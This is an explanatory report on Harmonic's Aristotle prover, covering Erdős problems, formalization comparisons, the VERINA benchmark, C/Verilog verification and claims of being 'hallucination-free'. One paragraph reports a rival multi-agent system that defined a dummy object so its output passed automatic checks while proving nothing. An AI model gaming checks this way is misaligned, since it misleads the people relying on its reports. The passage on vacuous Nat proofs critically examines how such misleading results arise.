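Other software can send Aristotle jobs through its programming interface (API), and Harmonic supplies a Python library and a command-line tool for it. According to Smithery's *IMO Gold Medal level Lean4 theorem proving via Harmonic API*, a third-party guide, a user can put a known solution in a comment in the Lean file for Aristotle to follow. This option makes reported successes harder to interpret, because Aristotle may have started from a full argument that a person or another AI wrote.

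In March 2026 Harmonic launched Aristotle Agent, which it marketed as the first autonomous mathematician. The Agent was free, according to the headline of aiwereld.nl's *Harmonic lanceert gratis autonome wiskunde AI Aristotle Agent lost complexe problemen op* (2026). Harmonic also claimed first place on ProofBench, a benchmark of AI-written proofs. The next strong model could take that place, and the ranking is weak evidence of autonomy because the problems in a benchmark are already chosen, while mathematicians spend much of their time deciding what to prove.

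### Filling in proofs

The Lean version of Terence Tao's analysis textbook leaves the exercises as gaps for the reader to fill. Aristotle disproved the exercise about an isolated point, one of four that the Harmonic Team reports as false as written.

The best outside account of this kind of work is by Nanniyur and Jayanti (2026), in *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points*, which first appeared in March. Toom-Cook is a family of methods for multiplying very large numbers. To multiply 23 by 14, for example, one can write them as 2u + 3 and u + 4, where u stands for 10:

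1. At u = 0, 1 and 2, the first expression equals 3, 5 and 7, and the second equals 4, 5 and 6.
2. The products are 12, 25 and 42.
3. The only quadratic with these three values is 2u² + 11u + 12.
4. At u = 10 it equals 322, which is 23 × 14.

This takes three small multiplications, while the school method takes four. For long numbers the saving is large, because the algorithm can do the smaller multiplications the same way. It needs a threshold number of digits below which it switches to ordinary multiplication, and that threshold must be chosen carefully. At u = 1,000, 2u + 3 equals 2,003, which has more digits than 23, so with a bad threshold the algorithm could produce ever longer numbers and never finish.

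Nanniyur and Jayanti, of Dartmouth College, worked out by hand a threshold of Ck/(k − 1) digits. Here k is the number of pieces into which the method splits each number, and C is an allowance for the digits that the chosen values of u can add. With two pieces and u values of 0, 1 and 2, C is 2 and the threshold is four digits. If the largest value of u is 1,000, C rises to 5 and the threshold to ten digits.

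Nanniyur and Jayanti then wrote the algorithm, the threshold and the main lemmas in Lean, and Aristotle proved the lemmas. For the final theorem, that the algorithm always returns the right product, they gave Aristotle only the statement. Aristotle proved that step 3 always recovers the right polynomial, and then used induction on the size of the numbers. GPT-5 helped them find results in Mathlib and choose strategies. In an earlier version of the project, they also used GPT-5 to prove that the algorithm finishes, but they have since redone those proofs with Aristotle alone.

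This saved real work on an algorithm people use, although the proof covers a mathematical description of the algorithm, not a working program. The humans came up with the threshold, which was the part that required a new idea, and divided the problem into pieces. They don't report how many attempts Aristotle needed.

### Formalizing known mathematics

Harmonic lists Niven's theorem among Aristotle's additions to Mathlib. The theorem concerns angles that are a rational number of degrees. If the sine of such an angle is also rational, it must be 0, ½, −½, 1 or −1. The sine of 30° is ½, for instance, while the sine of 40° is about 0.64, so it must be irrational. The theorem is decades old, but Mathlib lacked a formal proof of it until Aristotle produced one.

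Proofs in a library need to be easy for other people to maintain, as well as valid. Harmonic claims that leaders of large formalization projects increasingly accept Aristotle's code without changes, but it names no projects on the page. Evidence from another company's proofs gives reason to want examples. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) found that 40% of a large collection of OpenAI's formal proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The 40% figure may not apply to Aristotle, whose Olympiad solutions were only a small comparison set in the study.

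Mathematicians have also begun to send Aristotle their papers before publishing them. *A counterexample to a conjecture of Sárközy on sums and products* (2026) includes Aristotle's formal proofs of its four main statements. A referee can then focus on whether the result is interesting and whether the Lean statements match the paper.

Whole papers are harder for Aristotle when the proofs are long. In the June 2026 comparison in *LeanMarathon*, described earlier, Aristotle still had two gaps in its formalization of an Erdős–Graham paper after more than 40 hours, while the rival system finished. Both systems received the paper's source text and the same list of theorems to prove, but the rival system's developers ran the comparison.

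The rival divides the work among many agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One agent drafts a Lean file that states every lemma and leaves the proofs blank. Another checks that the main statements have the same meaning as in the paper. Workers then prove one lemma each, in parallel, and may not edit another worker's part of the file. If a worker reports that a lemma is false or badly stated, a repair agent rereads the paper and corrects the lemma. The Erdős–Graham paper took 58 workers and seven rounds of repair, and cost about $257 at OpenAI's prices.

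One of Aristotle's two gaps was in an estimate whose published proof contains a mistake. The proof assumes that a certain term of a sequence is large, but an earlier condition guarantees this only for the next term. The rival's worker flagged the step, and the repair agent changed a supporting lemma so that the proof worked. The mistake makes Aristotle's failure easier to understand, though the rival started from the same flawed text.

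On the second paper, about an Erdős problem numbered 1196, Aristotle stopped at a fact about the sum

1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + …

which increases as s increases. The human authors had compressed the reason into a single sentence. Mathlib had no such result, and the rival spent five of its six rounds of repair building one out of facts about probability distributions. Aristotle's report noted that another company, Math Inc., had already formalized the theorem, and took this as a sign that the job usually needs a dedicated team.

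The comparison has further weaknesses. The developers give costs for their own system but not for Aristotle, and they count four target theorems in the Erdős–Graham paper when describing their own run but three in the comparison. They also didn't give Aristotle the lemmas one at a time, which is closer to how Nanniyur and Jayanti used it. It may do much better that way. The test still shows that in mid-2026 a mathematician could not rely on Aristotle to return a finished formalization of a difficult paper.

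The rival's developers gave it OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture about distances between points in the plane. The disproof needs number theory that Mathlib lacks, so the rival's agents defined a dummy object in place of the missing theory. The result passed the automatic checks but proved nothing of interest, and the run never reached the theorem.

### A known theorem without its proof

In *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lau (2026) gave Aristotle Problem 6 of the 2009 Olympiad, on which students averaged 0.168 points out of seven. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, but Lau did not supply a proof, so the task falls somewhere between formalization and discovery.

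In the problem, a grasshopper makes n jumps to the right, all of different whole-number lengths. There are n − 1 forbidden points, and the place where it finishes isn't one of them. The task is to prove that the jumps can be ordered so that the grasshopper never lands on a forbidden point. If the jumps are 1, 2 and 4 and the forbidden points are 1 and 3, the order 2, 4, 1 works, because the grasshopper lands on 2, 6 and 7.

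Lau stated the problem in English, asked for a complete proof and told Aristotle not to cite the problem as a known result. Aristotle ran for about eight hours. It wrote a sound formal statement, slightly more general than the original, and proved four lemmas. Among other things, the lemmas show that swapping two neighbouring jumps changes only one landing point. They also show that if an order of jumps maximizes the sum of the permitted landing points but hits a forbidden point, swapping the jump that led there with the next one gives a new landing point that is also forbidden.

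To finish the proof, Aristotle would have had to show that such swaps lead to at least n different forbidden points, contradicting the fact that there are only n − 1. It described this counting step in its summary but didn't prove it, and the main theorem still ended in `sorry`. The four lemmas are correct, but as Lau points out, they do not imply the theorem.

One run on one problem can't give a success rate, but the result resembles Aristotle's failure on Problem 6 in 2025. Both are combinatorics problems whose proofs must account for a whole arrangement at once. That might be difficult for a search that proves one small goal after another, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

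### Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of open problems in his papers. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in early 2023 because he found it hard to remember which were still open, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The site has become a popular place to test AI.

Aristotle's first well-known result on an Erdős problem was for problem 124, about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on it in late November 2025, and within hours it found a proof and wrote it in Lean. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) correctly describes the result as a proof of a variant. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out an important condition in two of them. Tao explained in a comment quoted on Hacker News that, without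 the condition, the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion.

Brown's criterion applies to a list of whole numbers that starts with 1 and never decreases. If each number is at most one more than the sum of all those before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of different entries in the list. The list 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on qualifies. Bloom wrote on the Lean community's forum that Aristotle's proof was correct but the problem had turned out to be very easy, and he doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it before. Aristotle found this proof without being given one, unlike in the more famous case that followed.

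Problem 728 is about factorials, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. It asks how large k = a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × k!, provided that a and b stay below a fixed fraction of n. If a is 5, b is 3 and n is 6, then k is 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 does divide 6! × 2! = 1,440. The January 2026 solution shows that k can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, records who did what:

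| Date | Who | Step |
|---|---|---|
| by 4 January | GPT-5.2 Pro | wrote an informal argument for one reading of the problem |
| by 4 January | Aristotle | produced a Lean proof from it, which Kevin Barreto announced |
| 4–5 January | users of Bloom's site | agreed on what the vague wording should mean, and judged the proof a partial result |
| 5 January | Barreto | asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to the agreed version, which it did |
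| 6 January | Aristotle | produced a Lean proof of the agreed version |
| 6 January | Boris Alexeev | ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof |
| later in January | Nat Sothanaphan, with ChatGPT | translated the Lean proof into prose |

The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition then becomes that the number of ways to choose k objects from m + k must divide the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. These numbers are called binomial coefficients. In the example above, m is 3 and k is 2, and 10 divides 20. With m = 4 and k = 2, the condition fails because 15 doesn't divide 70.

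A nineteenth-century theorem by Ernst Kummer explains the failure. The number of times a prime p divides the second coefficient equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. In base 3 the number 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 involves no carrying, so 3 does not divide 70, although it does divide 15.

The proof therefore uses an m that produces many carries in base p for every prime p up to 2k. (Larger primes never cause trouble.) In addition, none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k can be divisible by an unusually high power of one of these primes. The proof shows that such an m exists without constructing one. It counts the unsuitable numbers between a large number M and 2M and shows that there are fewer of them than there are numbers in the range.

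Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by AI acting autonomously. It nearly didn't get that label, because some users thought the second argument relied on a person's mathematical observation. Barreto explained that it did not, and Tao vouched for him. But people on the forum did decide what the question was, which affected the outcome because the first proof had answered a different question.

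Harmonic deserves less credit for the idea behind the proof than the headlines might suggest. In the online discussion *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, a commenter who claimed to work for the company wrote that Aristotle had probably followed an English proof, which agrees with Sothanaphan's account. Aristotle supplied the formal proof, which gave confidence that GPT-5.2 Pro's argument could be made to work.

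The result seems to be new. A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none for this one. The method is less original, since Carl Pomerance had studied very similar questions in 2015. When forum users wrote to him, he replied on 11 January that a small change to his old argument should give a similar result. He then wrote up the argument, with a slightly stronger bound than the first version of Sothanaphan's general theorem. By then AI systems had also solved problems 729 and 401, which both needed only modifications of the same proof.

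Other users copied the combination. Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to write a proof for problem 397 and Aristotle to formalize it, and Tao accepted the proof, according to eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem*.

Aristotle contributed more to the mathematics in *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026). ChatGPT had drafted a proof that depended on an injection, a rule that never sends two different inputs to the same output. After Aristotle formalized all the results, the mathematicians noticed that ChatGPT's rule was not an injection. This confused them, because Lean had accepted the proof. They translated the Lean code back into prose and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with a similar one that worked. The published paper uses Aristotle's rule. This is the clearest case of Aristotle repairing a research argument,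 and it also shows that people may know little about a formal proof they have not read.

These successes are weak evidence of how Aristotle or any other AI would do on a typical Erdős problem. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports Tao's warning that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones never received serious attention. Failed attempts also tend to go unreported. A database described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* puts the success rate of AI attempts at only one or two percent.

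A fairer test fixes the problems in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) did this with 68 problems that were open in August 2026, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Each AI had to settle them in Lean, without help, on a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%).

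## From theorems to software and chips

On 27 October 2026 Harmonic began selling Aristotle to engineers for checking software written in C, the language of much firmware and many operating systems, and chip designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Nanniyur and Jayanti had already used Aristotle to verify a mathematical description of a multiplication algorithm, whereas the new product starts from the engineers' own code.

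### A program as a theorem

Programmers usually look for mistakes by running a program on chosen inputs, but they can't try every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has more than 10³⁸ possible inputs. A proof can cover all of them without checking each one, just as a proof can cover all whole numbers.

The theorem to prove has two main parts. A precondition is what must be true before the program runs, and a postcondition is what must be true afterwards. The program is correct, relative to this specification, if every run that meets the precondition also meets the postcondition. Here is a small Lean program that takes money out of an account, followed by its theorem:

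```lean
def withdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  balance - amount

theorem withdraw_correct (balance amount : Nat)
    (h : amount ≤ balance) :
    withdraw balance amount + amount = balance := by
  unfold withdraw
  omega
```

The precondition h limits the withdrawal to the money in the account. The postcondition is that the new balance plus the withdrawal equals the old balance. `unfold` replaces the program's name with its definition, and `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, completes the proof.

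Without h, the theorem is false. If the balance is 3 and the withdrawal is 5, the program returns 0, because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero. Adding the withdrawal back gives 5, not 3. A programmer who sees this counterexample knows that the program needs a check for overdrafts.

Loops take more work because the proof requires a fact that stays true throughout the loop, called a loop invariant. For a program that adds up a list by keeping a running total, the invariant is that the total after k steps equals the sum of the first k entries. The proof proceeds by ordinary mathematical induction, showing that the invariant holds at the start and that each step preserves it.

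Few companies have verified their software this way because the proofs take so much work. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler for C, are eight times as long as the compiler. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. The Dafny language has automated proof tools that reduce this labour, but its users often still have to write loop invariants, which most developers have never learned to do.

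A language model could do much of this writing. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proof scripts is one of the best uses for such models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. He would then prefer AI-written code with a proof to human-written code without one.

### The VERINA result

Harmonic tested Aristotle on programs almost a year before it had a product for them. It used VERINA, a benchmark from researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta for AI systems that write code and prove it correct. Harmonic's Shanker (2025) announced a score of 96.8% to the Lean community on 3 December, in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*. The score covers only the verification part of the benchmark. Each of the 189 entries came with a precondition, a program, a postcondition and a theorem connecting them, and Aristotle had to settle the theorem.

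Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 theorems (84.7%) and disproved another 23. The 96.8% figure includes both.

Disproofs should count as successes, because a mistake in the program or its specification can make a theorem false, and no system can prove a false theorem. Since 23 of the theorems are false, at most 166 can be true, and Aristotle proved 160 of those. A disproof is also often more useful to a programmer than a proof, because it comes with an input on which something goes wrong.

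One of the proofs concerns a program that finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For the list 3, 1, 2, the answer is 2, from the subsequence 1, 2. The postcondition describes a simple method, which is to form every subsequence, keep the strictly increasing ones and take the greatest length. This is too slow for long lists, since a list of 30 numbers has more than a billion subsequences. But a specification can be slow as long as it is easy to understand, because the proof allows people to use a fast program that is much harder to read.

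Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* describes in detail how Aristotle disproved the correctness of a program that picks the k most frequent numbers in a list. Its counterexample was the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with k = 2. Both 4 and 1 appear twice, and the postcondition requires the program to put 4 first because it appears earlier in the list, but the program breaks the tie differently. Harmonic first calls this a bug in the algorithm and later blames the postcondition. Either description could be right, because a counterexample shows only that a program and its specification disagree, and a person has to decide which to change.

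Aristotle's disproof ends with `native_decide`, the tactic that caused the argument over its Olympiad proofs because the kernel doesn't check the calculation. This matters little here, because anyone can run the program on the list of five numbers.

The score is promising but gives little evidence of how well Aristotle would handle large software. Harmonic ran the test itself and compared Aristotle with the language models that VERINA's creators had tested when they built the benchmark. The examples Harmonic highlights, such as sorting a list or compressing repeated letters, are textbook exercises.

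### How the C and Verilog product works

Real C code is not written in Lean, so the product begins with a translation. Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*, describes the process:

1. A compiler turns the C or Verilog code into Lean. This compiler is a fixed program with no AI in it, so the same code always gives the same translation.
2. The user chooses the properties to prove. If the code contains assertions (statements that something must be true at a certain point), the compiler turns them into Lean theorems. If the user describes a property in plain English, an AI writes the theorem.
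3. Aristotle searches for a proof, and Lean checks each step.
4. Each property comes back as proved, refuted or unresolved. A proof comes with a list of the assumptions behind it, and a refutation comes with a counterexample that the user can run on the original code.

Aristotle can also analyze the code and suggest properties to check, according to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026). This helps a team that has never written a specification, though the team still has to judge whether the suggested properties are the ones it cares about.

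Harmonic illustrates the process with Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites used. Researchers disclosed the bug in 2014. A computer could send a server a short message, state its length and ask for the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the real one, so someone could send a single letter, claim it was 64,000 letters long, and receive the letter followed by tens of thousands of bytes from the server's memory. Those bytes sometimes included passwords or encryption keys.

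In Harmonic's example, the user types, "The response is never longer than the request," and an AI turns the sentence into a theorem about every possible request. The theorem is false for the faulty code, and the one-letter message with the inflated length is a counterexample. After a programmer adds the missing comparison, the theorem can be proved. Ruling out a response of the right length with the wrong contents would require a separate theorem.

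C is hard to reason about because one part of a program can write to memory that another part is using. Harmonic's compiler handles this with separation logic, a way of stating which region of memory each piece of code uses. If two functions use separate regions, a proof about one stays valid whatever the other does, so each proof doesn't have to account for the whole program.

On its product page, Harmonic promises proofs that C code has "no undefined behavior". Undefined behavior means operations for which the C standard specifies no result, such as reading past the end of a list, and attackers often exploit them. EconoTimes says more cautiously that the proofs cover some forms of undefined behavior, and a buyer should find out which ones.

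Keeping AI out of the translation was sensible, because a language model might tidy up the code and remove the very bug the engineers wanted to find. But users have to trust the fixed compiler, because an error in it would make Lean check a slightly different program. The ordinary compiler that later turns the C code into machine instructions can add errors too, unless the team uses a verified one such as CompCert.

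Anthropic acknowledges the same weakness in FlashProve, its prototype for proving which language model produced a given reply. The team proved the protocol sound in Lean but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code agree, so someone has to compare the Lean statements by hand, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

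### Tensordyne, LibTomMath and DIII-D

Harmonic has published results from three places:

| Case | Code | Reported result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensordyne, a chip company | Verilog | bugs that appear only after 110,000 clock cycles | Harmonic, in a case study |
| LibTomMath, an open-source library | C | three bugs fixed, one operation 31–38% faster | Harmonic, in internal tests |
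| DIII-D, existing diagnostic system | Verilog | several rare errors | authors affiliated with General Atomics |
| DIII-D, code conversion | C and Verilog | two equivalent versions in four hours | authors affiliated with General Atomics |

Chip designers have a strong reason to look for bugs early, since they can't rewire a finished chip with a software update. According to the Stanford lecture slides *Conclusions and Bigger Picture*, over 85% of hardware projects have a critical bug in the first manufactured chips, even though verification takes more than half of the effort.

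A clock cycle is one tick of a chip's internal clock. At a billion ticks a second, 110,000 cycles take about a tenth of a millisecond, so a finished chip could reach Tensordyne's bugs almost at once. Before manufacture, engineers can run the design only in simulation, which is far slower and follows one sequence of inputs at a time. Many formal tools also stop early, producing bounded proofs that rule out errors only for a limited number of steps. If a 17-bit counter causes a problem when it overflows after 131,072 cycles, a bounded check of the first 1,000 will miss the problem. An unbounded proof uses induction to cover every cycle, much like the proof about the running total.

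Unbounded proofs about chips predate Aristotle. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) reports that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge used Jasper, a commercial program from Cadence, to prove that a Microsoft processor core handles memory as its specification requires. They had to divide the problem into simple properties and build up to harder ones, and few chip companies employ people who can do that. Jonathan Ko, a verification engineer at Tensordyne, says on Harmonic's page that Aristotle is "nearly fire-and-forget" and can handle designs that traditional tools can't. Aristotle also compares Tensordyne's written specifications with the design and points out ambiguities. Ko has used Aristotle and has relevant expertise, but his statement contains no figures, and Harmonic chose to publish it.

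LibTomMath does arithmetic on numbers too large for a processor to handle directly. The programming language Tcl and the remote-login program Dropbear SSH both use it. Harmonic fixed three bugs in LibTomMath with Aristotle and sped up its modular exponentiation, according to *ИИ научился математически доказывать, что код рабочий. Осталось убедить в этом компьютер* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the launch. Modular exponentiation raises a number to a power and keeps only the remainder after a division. For example, 3⁵ is 243, which leaves 5 when divided by 7. Cryptography uses this operation constantly, with numbers hundreds of digits long.

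Harmonic claims to have proved that its faster version of LibTomMath meets the same specification as before. Lean can check that claim but not the speed, which depends on the computer and the test. Cryptographic code can also give correct answers and still leak secrets. If a routine takes longer for some secret keys than for others, an attacker who measures the time may be able to work out the key. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written entirely by language models, therefore proves in Lean that its code gives the right answers and that its timing doesn't depend on secrets. Users of Harmonic's faster LibTomMath should want to know whether its proof covers timing too.

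The DIII-D results are the most independent of the three, because the people who used Aristotle reported them. They presented their findings from the fusion laboratory in an abstract for an International Atomic Energy Agency workshop on 9–11 November 2026. EconoTimes gives the fullest account of the abstract. The researchers used Aristotle to examine Verilog code already running in a Thomson-scattering system, which measures a plasma by shining a laser through it. Aristotle found several rare errors that the researchers estimate could have taken days to find by hand.

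In a separate exercise, Aristotle used a research paper and a 254-word prompt to recreate C code that calculates the plasma's "attachment fraction", a measure of how far its exhaust stays in contact with the wall. It then wrote a Verilog version for a reprogrammable chip and proved on the first attempt that the two versions agree bit for bit. The work took four hours in total.

CNA describes this exercise as rebuilding part of the laboratory's reactor-control software, which is accurate if "part" means one algorithm. The proof shows only that the C and Verilog versions match each other, so if Aristotle had misread the paper, both could contain the same mistake. Mitchell Clark of General Atomics, who was due to present the work, says that Aristotle reproduced an algorithm the laboratory already had, so his team could compare the new code with the old. Although Clark also praises the product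 on Harmonic's website, and an abstract gives far less detail than a full paper, his team's account is better evidence than a company's tests of its own product.

Antipov points out that no outsider has yet compared Aristotle with other verification tools on the same code. For Tensordyne, a simple test in principle would be to give the same block to an expert using Jasper and measure how long the expert takes to find the bugs.

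### Who found the PHP flaws

Six days before Harmonic's launch, the maintainers of PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, released an urgent patch for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without a password. CNA's report on the launch says that researchers had found the flaws with "the technology". The phrase makes sense only as a reference to AI in general, but a reader could easily take it to mean Aristotle, which the report introduces just before mentioning the flaws.

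Researchers at the security company Calif found the flaws first. OpenAI had invited Calif to its Patch the Planet program on 30 July, and Ryan Austin found several lines of attack on 1 August, according to the timeline in OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026). Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reported the first flaw to PHP on 11 August. Wiz, a security company that Google owns, found it independently on 19 August using Google's Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-5.6 Sol and a tool of its own. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* adds that OpenAI later found the flaws independently. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) credits Wiz alone and lists the same three tools. None of these accounts credits Harmonic or Aristotle with any part in the discovery.

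People deserve some of the credit too. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years but had not realized how serious it was. Austin also cautioned that no model finds every bug from simple prompts.

### Rivals in code verification

Harmonic has many competitors. Cade Metz of The New York Times names the start-ups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, as companies that hope to verify the world's software with Lean. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor, is co-founder and joint chief executive of &Truth, which wants to cut the time verification takes from years to hours or days. Metz reports the start-ups' ambitions but no verified programs, and Logical Intelligence's near-perfect score on PutnamBench was for mathematics, so there is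 no sound way yet to rank them against Harmonic at verifying software.

Anthropic has published more substantial results from a project with Theorem, a company that specializes in verifying programs. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude proved safety properties for 239 entry points (functions that other software calls) in 123 open-source libraries, and that the project uncovered hundreds of hidden bugs. The proofs show that these functions won't crash under stated conditions. Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, checks the proofs, so Anthropic does not rely on Lean alone.

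The project gets its specifications from fuzz tests, which many libraries already have and which feed a program enormous numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes. Claude turned each test into a statement that no permitted input causes a crash, then tried to prove it. One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, which explains how years of random testing could miss it. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

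| | Harmonic | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI reasons about | C and Verilog, translated into Lean | compiled machine code for RISC-V processors |
| Proof checker | Lean | Rocq |
| Source of the specifications | assertions, plain English or Aristotle's suggestions | existing fuzz tests |
| Published results | three organizations or projects | 123 libraries |
| Main limit | depends on the translation from C or Verilog | single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux |

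Anthropic's evidence is much broader. Its proofs also apply to machine code, so nobody has to trust the C compiler that produced it. Harmonic's tool attempts more in other respects, since it covers chip designs, and a proof that LibTomMath returns the right number establishes more than a proof that it doesn't crash. Harmonic also sells a product that companies can use on their own code, while Anthropic's project is research.

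### Why code is harder than mathematics

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI's success with Erdős problems will carry over to software, because both depend on constructing proofs. The argument is sound for the proofs themselves. Most facts about a program are also shallower than a research theorem, and they are numerous and tedious to prove, which is a good reason to have a machine do it.

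The difficulty lies mainly outside the proof itself. A mathematician usually starts with a statement to prove, and the rules of mathematics have long been stable, but nobody has written down exactly what most software should do. Metz notes that people must supply this specification before an AI can prove anything, that designers can't foresee everything users will do, and that training an AI for this work is significantly harder. Thousands of theorems use Mathlib's shared definitions, but each company's code has its own data structures and conventions.

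Programs also depend on the machine around them. The PHP flaws arose when the server ran out of memory while building a piece of data. The program jumped to its clean-up code, which treated the half-built data as complete. A proof that assumed memory never ran out would have been valid but would have missed the flaws. Harmonic's list of assumptions is therefore one of the most useful parts of its reports.

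Finally, a theorem stays proved, but a programmer may alter a function ten times in a week, and any of those changes can break its proof. Harmonic lets teams store their properties alongside the code and run Aristotle again after each change. If re-proving code after a small change takes little work, this could be the product's greatest practical advantage, because it would remove the upkeep that has made verified software so expensive.

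### What the move says about Harmonic's strategy

Harmonic's interest in software dates back to at least July 2025. When it announced its Olympiad result that month, it called checking AI-written code a bottleneck, and The Decoder listed computer science among the company's long-term goals. The VERINA test followed in December, long before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026 and Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so neither result could have prompted that interest.

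Achim and Tenev seem to have used mathematics to build and advertise a reasoning system that they always meant to sell outside mathematics. Their choice of C and Verilog fits this, since undetected errors cost the most in those languages and chip companies already pay for verification. Mathematicians gave Harmonic difficult problems and good publicity, but they have little money to spend on proofs.

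Competition from larger laboratories has made the move more urgent. A small company can no longer count on having the best AI for mathematics, and it can't outspend its rivals. The Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Harmonic has raised $295 million in total. The larger laboratories are now working on code verification too, so Harmonic still competes with them when it sells to engineers.

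Harmonic's best defence against competitors is probably the part of its product that contains no AI. If several companies' models can write the proofs, customers will care more about a reliable translation from Verilog into Lean, counterexamples they can run, and a tool that works inside their own network. These take years of careful engineering, and a better language model doesn't replace them. A rival with more money could also build them, so Harmonic has reason to win chip customers quickly.

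## "Hallucination-free" and the gap between a formal statement and its meaning

On 28 July 2025, the day it announced its Olympiad result, Harmonic began releasing a test version of a phone app. According to The Decoder, users could photograph a mathematical problem, and the app showed a solution with its Lean code. In its press release, Harmonic called Aristotle "the only AI model built from the ground up to be hallucination-free".

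Achim limited the claim somewhat, telling TechCrunch that the guarantee covered "the domains that Aristotle supports, which are quantitative reasoning domains". TechBriefly (2025) reports that he made the claim because Aristotle writes its answers in Lean and a process without AI checks them before the user sees them.

That limits the subjects Aristotle covers but leaves open what "no hallucinations" means within them. It could mean that the proof has no invalid step, that the user gets the right answer to her question, or that everything Aristotle tells her is true. Lean rules out only invalid steps, apart from rare errors in its kernel. The press release went further and said that Harmonic's technology "guarantees accuracy".

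### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose a student photographs this exercise: "Show that n² − 4n + 3 is never negative when n is a whole number." The exercise contains a mistake, because at n = 2 the expression equals 4 − 8 + 3 = −1. Her question goes through several stages before she sees an answer:

| Stage | Who does it | What Lean checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the photograph | AI | nothing |
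| Translating the question into a formal statement | AI | that the statement is valid Lean, but not that it matches the question |
| Proving the formal statement | AI | every step, by the kernel |
| Explaining the result in English | AI | nothing |

If a problem asks for a number, a language model also has to propose one. The kernel then checks a proof that the number fits the formal statement, so a wrong number can pass this check only if the statement is wrong too.

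Lean ignores the English comments in a file, so they belong in the last row. The Harmonic Team argues in *Aristotle* that the comments in a finished proof give a corrected account of the argument because they follow the structure of the checked code. This is a reason to expect good comments, but Aristotle can still write a false comment above a valid line of code.

An AI might translate the student's exercise like this:

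```lean
theorem never_negative (n : Nat) :
    n^2 - 4*n + 3 ≥ 0 := by
  exact Nat.zero_le _
```

`Nat` is Lean's type for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it looks like a natural choice for "whole number". But subtraction in `Nat` stops at zero, as in the bank-withdrawal program, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The formal statement is therefore about a different expression:

| n | n² − 4n + 3 in ordinary arithmetic | The same expression in `Nat` |
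|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 |

The proof cites the fact that no `Nat` is less than zero, which would work for any expression in that position. The kernel accepts it, the file has no `sorry`, and the student is left believing a false claim. If the translation had used `Int`, Lean's type for integers, the theorem would have been false and Aristotle could have refuted it with n = 2.

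The same convention can also make a true claim false. The identity (n − 2)² = n² − 4n + 4 fails in `Nat` at n = 1, where the left side is 0 and the right side is 4. This error does less harm because the false statement can't be proved and the counterexample reveals the faulty translation.

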